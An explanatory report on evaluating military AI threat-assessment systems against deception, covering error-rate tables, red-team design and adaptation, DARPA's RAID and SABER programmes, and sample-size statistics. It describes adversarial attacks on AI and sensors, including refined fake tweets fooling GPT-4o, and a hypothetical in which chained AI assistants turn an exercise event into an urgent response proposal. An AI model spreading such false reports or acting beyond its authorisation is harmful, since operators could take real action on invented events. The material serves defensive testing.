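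| Test cases | Right answers from an easily fooled system | Right answers from an overcautious system |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ordinary raids | 95 | 95 |
| 100 faults | 95 | 95 |
| 100 deceptions | 55 | 95 |
| 100 raids that follow a run of exposed deceptions | 95 | 55 |
| Overall accuracy | 85% | 85% |

The two systems are equally accurate, but one responds to 45% of deceptions and the other misses 45% of the raids that follow a run of fakes.

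The test also contains two raids for every deception, whereas the station receives 30 deceptions for every nine raids. At the station's rates, only 38% of the easily fooled system's alarms would be real. Even if every raid followed a run of deceptions, 74% of the overcautious system's alarms would be real, but in that case it would miss about four of the nine raids.

With the original loss values, the easily fooled system would lose about 23 units over 100,000 hours and the overcautious one about 83. If responding to a deception did 6 units of harm instead of 1, each would lose about 90.

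Testers should report the miss rate with and without earlier deceptions, and separate false-alarm rates for faults and deceptions. They should also calculate what share of alarms would be real at the expected base rate.

Accuracy doesn't reflect speed either. In the 2005 experiments with RAID, the DARPA software that predicted an enemy's moves, Ownby and Kott found that the software and a human staff generally identified the same demoralised enemy teams, but RAID did so 10 to 15 minutes sooner. An average time can mislead if it covers only solved cases, because a system that leaves hard cases unsolved will look fast. The share of all cases that the system decides correctly before the deadline is a better measure.

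### Running the test in order

#### Fix the costs and the threshold

The testers should write down the weight given to each type of error, the action threshold and the pass mark before they see any results. Otherwise, the developers could choose whichever threshold makes their system look best.

#### Record normal operation

The recording should cover bad weather, maintenance and shift changes. It shows how often the system raises false alarms when nobody is trying to fool it. Testers can also replay the same recorded night with a raid or a fake added, and compare the system's responses. They should keep some of the recording from the developers, who might otherwise tune the system to it.

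A good result at this stage is only a baseline. *White paper* (2026), on how civilian software research could be useful in defence, warns that testing a model only in normal conditions gives no evidence of how it will behave once an adversary is active.

#### Inject faults

Testers can then freeze the camera's picture, disconnect the radar, shift a clock or send the same message twice. Carnegie Mellon University's slide deck *STPA-SEC for AI* (2026) argues that accidents and attacks arise from the same design flaws and differ mainly in intent. If a crew doesn't notice when the camera freezes by accident, an adversary could freeze it on purpose. But accidental faults seldom make two sensors report the same false raid, so the test also needs people who try to cause this.

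#### Let a red team design deceptions

A red team is a group of testers who play the adversary. Carnegie Mellon's slides recommend that it design attacks to cause the most harmful behaviour, not just look for ways around security controls. At the radar station, such an attack could aim to get the harbour emptied or to teach the crew to ignore the next raid.

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, criticise current AI red teaming for focusing on flaws in individual models and overlooking the people and software around them. The station's red team should therefore be free to phone the duty officer or forge a message from the next base, as well as feed false pictures to the classifier.

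Testing also needs limits. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and Lucassen, 2025) recommends that teams testing AI adopt the formal rules of engagement that computer security teams already use. At the station, these rules would cover which equipment the testers may touch and who can stop the test.

Software can extend the search by running many simulated scenarios to find those in which the system fails. According to *White paper*, this method could transfer directly to defence and find failures more cheaply than field trials, but it does not yet cover some conditions, including jamming and spoofing.

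#### Let the red team adapt

After each round, the red team should see how the system responded and try again. In Shafee and colleagues' study of fake security warnings, GPT-4o accepted many more of the fake tweets after the researchers refined them, so a test that stopped after one round would have made the model look more reliable than it was.

The defenders should also have a chance to repair the system between rounds. Sinha and colleagues note that AI systems often contain flaws that nobody can patch. For those flaws, the remedy may be to restrict what the system can do without approval.

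#### Add surprising true events

Testers should include real threats that look odd, such as a raid that comes from an unexpected direction or uses the same formation as earlier fakes. They should also include harmless surprises, such as a fleet of rescue boats.

To measure overcaution, testers can show the same raid to some crews after five exposed fakes and to others after a quiet night. The crews shouldn't know which group they are in. If 95% of crews detect the raid after a quiet night but only 55% do so after the fakes, the earlier deceptions have reduced the detection rate by 40 percentage points.

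### Keeping exercise data out of live systems

A realistic test produces convincing reports of attacks that aren't happening, and in November 1979 simulated data of this kind reached live warning screens. Armed forces now also use AI to write and analyse exercises. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* gives a hypothetical example of how a fictional event could be mistaken for a real one. One AI assistant summarises an invented missile strike, another turns the summary into a briefing, and a third finds the briefing and proposes an urgent response. If the exercise label is lost, an officer sees three consistent documents that all come from one invented event. The article doesn't claim that AI has caused such a mistake.

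The article recommends labels that stay with exercise data through every summary and export. It also recommends that training software have its own limited access rights, which expire and can't authorise real operations. The access limits are the stronger protection because they still work if a label is lost. Even if an AI model has been told it is in an exercise, the live system still needs to be set up to reject its orders.

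The simplest arrangement at the radar station would be to copy recordings from the live system to a separate test computer and allow no data back. For exercises that have to use real ships and radios, the officers should specify which actions the exercise may trigger, who is responsible, and when permission ends. They also need a signal that stops the exercise at once if a real raid arrives.

The barrier between exercises and live systems also needs testing. Eurasia Review suggests removing an exercise label, replaying an old briefing, and sending a simulated order towards a protected live service. Testers would record what the system blocked, what reached a person, and how long it took to regain control. They should also check whether other programs kept working on the false report after the program that started the work had stopped.

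### Scoring RAID's battlefield picture

Testing is easier in a simulation, where the testers know what was really there. *Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems* (Kott and Milks, 2016) describes how researchers used this knowledge to score RAID's fused picture, which combined many separate reports into an estimate of where enemy forces were.

The obvious test is whether the estimate is usually close enough to the truth. If S is the true state, S′ is the system's estimate and δ is the largest acceptable error, the system passes when

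P(|S − S′| < δ) > θ

where θ is the required probability of success. Kott and Milks object that this mixes up the quality of the system with the skill of the deceiver. A poor system could pass against a clumsy enemy, and a good one could fail against a clever enemy.

They therefore compare the system's error with that of an accepted standard, here a staff of human experts whose estimate is S″. The system passes when

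P(|S − S′| < |S − S″|) > ϑ

where ϑ is the required probability that the system's error is smaller than the staff's.

In these war games, the commander's side typically knew the positions of only 20–25% of the enemy force at the start. To score an estimate, the researchers drew a circle around each estimated enemy position and enlarged all the circles together until they contained half the actual positions. The radius at that point was the score, so a lower score was better. 60% of RAID's estimates scored 76 metres or less, while 60% of the human staff's scored 115 metres or less. About 34% of RAID's estimates scored 50 metres or less, compared with about 10% of the staff's.

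This is good evidence that RAID located the enemy more accurately than the staff did, but the score leaves out the half of the enemy that was hardest to find. A hidden platoon could be a kilometre from the nearest estimate without changing the result, and a deceiver may care most about that platoon. Kott and Milks acknowledge that a circle covering 60% of the positions could have led to significantly different conclusions.

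Comparing the software with people also has limits. If a trick fools the software and the staff equally, the software can pass despite being badly wrong, so testers should also report its actual error. Kott and Milks assume that the software's and the staff's estimates stay close whatever the deceiver does. That assumption would fail if an adversary found a trick that worked only on the software. The enemy players in these games had little chance to look for one, because nobody told them when they were facing RAID. This kept the comparison fair, but it meant the games didn't test the software against an enemy who studies it.

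### What small samples allow

RAID found four of the nine feints in the test, a rate of 44%, but nine feints are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 79%, so the result is consistent with a system that misses most feints or one that finds most of them. Estimating the rate to within ten percentage points would take about 100 feints.

The overall game scores have a similar problem. Ownby and Kott report that commanders did better with RAID than with the human staff in 11 of 18 pairs of games, with the two games in each pair held several days apart to limit learning. But if RAID and the staff were equally good, commanders would still do better with RAID in at least 11 of 18 pairs about 24% of the time.

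Rare false alarms take even longer to measure. Suppose the station wants to show with 95% confidence that false alarms occur less than once in 10,000 hours. If they occur independently at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in t hours follows from the standard formula in NIST's *Exponential*:

e^(−λt)

With λ at 1/10,000, this chance falls to 5% when t is about 30,000 hours, so the station would need almost three and a half years without a false alarm. One false alarm would raise the total to about 47,000 hours.

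A good system could easily fail this test. If its true rate were one false alarm in 20,000 hours, twice as good as required, it would have only a 22% chance of running for 30,000 hours without a false alarm. Ten stations could collect those hours in about four months, but only if their conditions were alike. Replaying the same quiet month many times wouldn't help, because the replays would contain no new weather or traffic.

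If an event has not occurred in n trials, and n is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who haven't yet seen a particular complication. By the same rule, a system that rejects all 60 staged deceptions in a test could still fail up to 5% of the time. The rule assumes that the trials are independent, and 60 small variations on towed reflectors are closer to one trial than to 60.

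### Red-team programmes for military AI

DARPA funded the GARD programme to develop ways of evaluating attacks on AI vision and autonomy software. Its newer programme, SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), is meant to build a red team that can test complete military systems in the settings where forces would use them. According to DARPA's *SABER*, researchers have usually tested attacks on AI in far more controlled conditions than a battlefield, so the operational risks "remain largely unknown".

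The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told SIGNAL Media in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had focused too much on the AI model. An adversary could also manipulate the surroundings, the sensors or the data links. DARPA quotes him as saying that nobody has fully explored how an adversary could combine such attacks.

Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, sets out a 24-month plan in which the red team attacks first a self-driving ground vehicle, then a drone. The experiments on each take place at the end of months 1, 3, 6 and 9 of a nine-month series, so the team can improve its methods between them. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the red team will receive different amounts of information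 about the system, to show how much inside knowledge helps.

The main measure is the red team's effectiveness:

R = 1 / (θ_P × P + θ_T × T + θ_C × C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, each on a common scale, and the θs are weights that add up to one. If an attack halves a vehicle's speed, T and C are also 0.5, and the weights are equal, R is 2. If the team improves the attack so that the vehicle keeps only a quarter of its speed, R rises to 2.4, a 20% increase. SABER's targets are a 20% increase for the third experiment and 40% for the fourth.

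Including time and cost is useful because an attack that takes months to prepare is less of a threat than one that anybody can repeat. But R could rise by 20% just because the attack had become cheaper, so its three parts need to be reported separately. Average speed, the main measure for the ground vehicle, doesn't capture too little caution, since a vehicle that ignored both fake and real obstacles might keep its speed up until it crashed. Tests of a threat-assessment system would also need to report the miss and false-alarm rates separately.

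No SABER results appear to be public yet. Military and Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems in February 2026. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests. For now, SABER offers ideas for test design but no evidence of how well military AI resists deception.

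### What success against known tricks leaves open

An adversary can look for a method of deception that nobody tested, and may choose it for that reason. A red team's deceptions are therefore not a random sample of what an adversary will try.

Suppose a system rejects all 100 deceptions in a test. By the surgeons' rule, it could still fail against up to 3% of similar ones. Now suppose there is a one in five chance that the adversary uses a new kind of trick, which works 90% of the time. The overall failure rate could then be about 20%, nearly all of it from the new trick. Another thousand trials of the old deceptions would barely change that figure.

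Testers can get some idea of how a system handles unfamiliar tricks by withholding a whole category of them from its developers. For example, the developers might train the system on reflectors and forged messages, while the red team saves heaters and smoke for the final test. A large drop in performance would be a clear warning. A small drop would be encouraging, but the test would still cover only tricks the red team had thought of.

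A system's failures in testing are easier to interpret than its successes. If a red team tricks the system into emptying the harbour with two boats and a week's preparation, the weakness is real, and an adversary with the same information would need no more boats or time. If the team fails after six months, the assessor can report what resources and information the team had, but can't conclude that the system is secure.

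Some conclusions hold even for deceptions that nobody has invented yet. For example, if a system uses the middle reading from five height sensors, an attack that corrupts only two of them cannot push the result outside the range of the other three. The assessor can therefore concentrate on whether a single attack could corrupt three.

Testers can also study how a crew recovers from a false conclusion without inventing a trick to produce it. They can insert the conclusion, such as "raid confirmed" when the sea is empty, directly into an isolated copy of the system and time how long the crew takes to notice and recall the ships. Then they can insert "no threat" during a simulated raid and see whether anything makes the crew look again.
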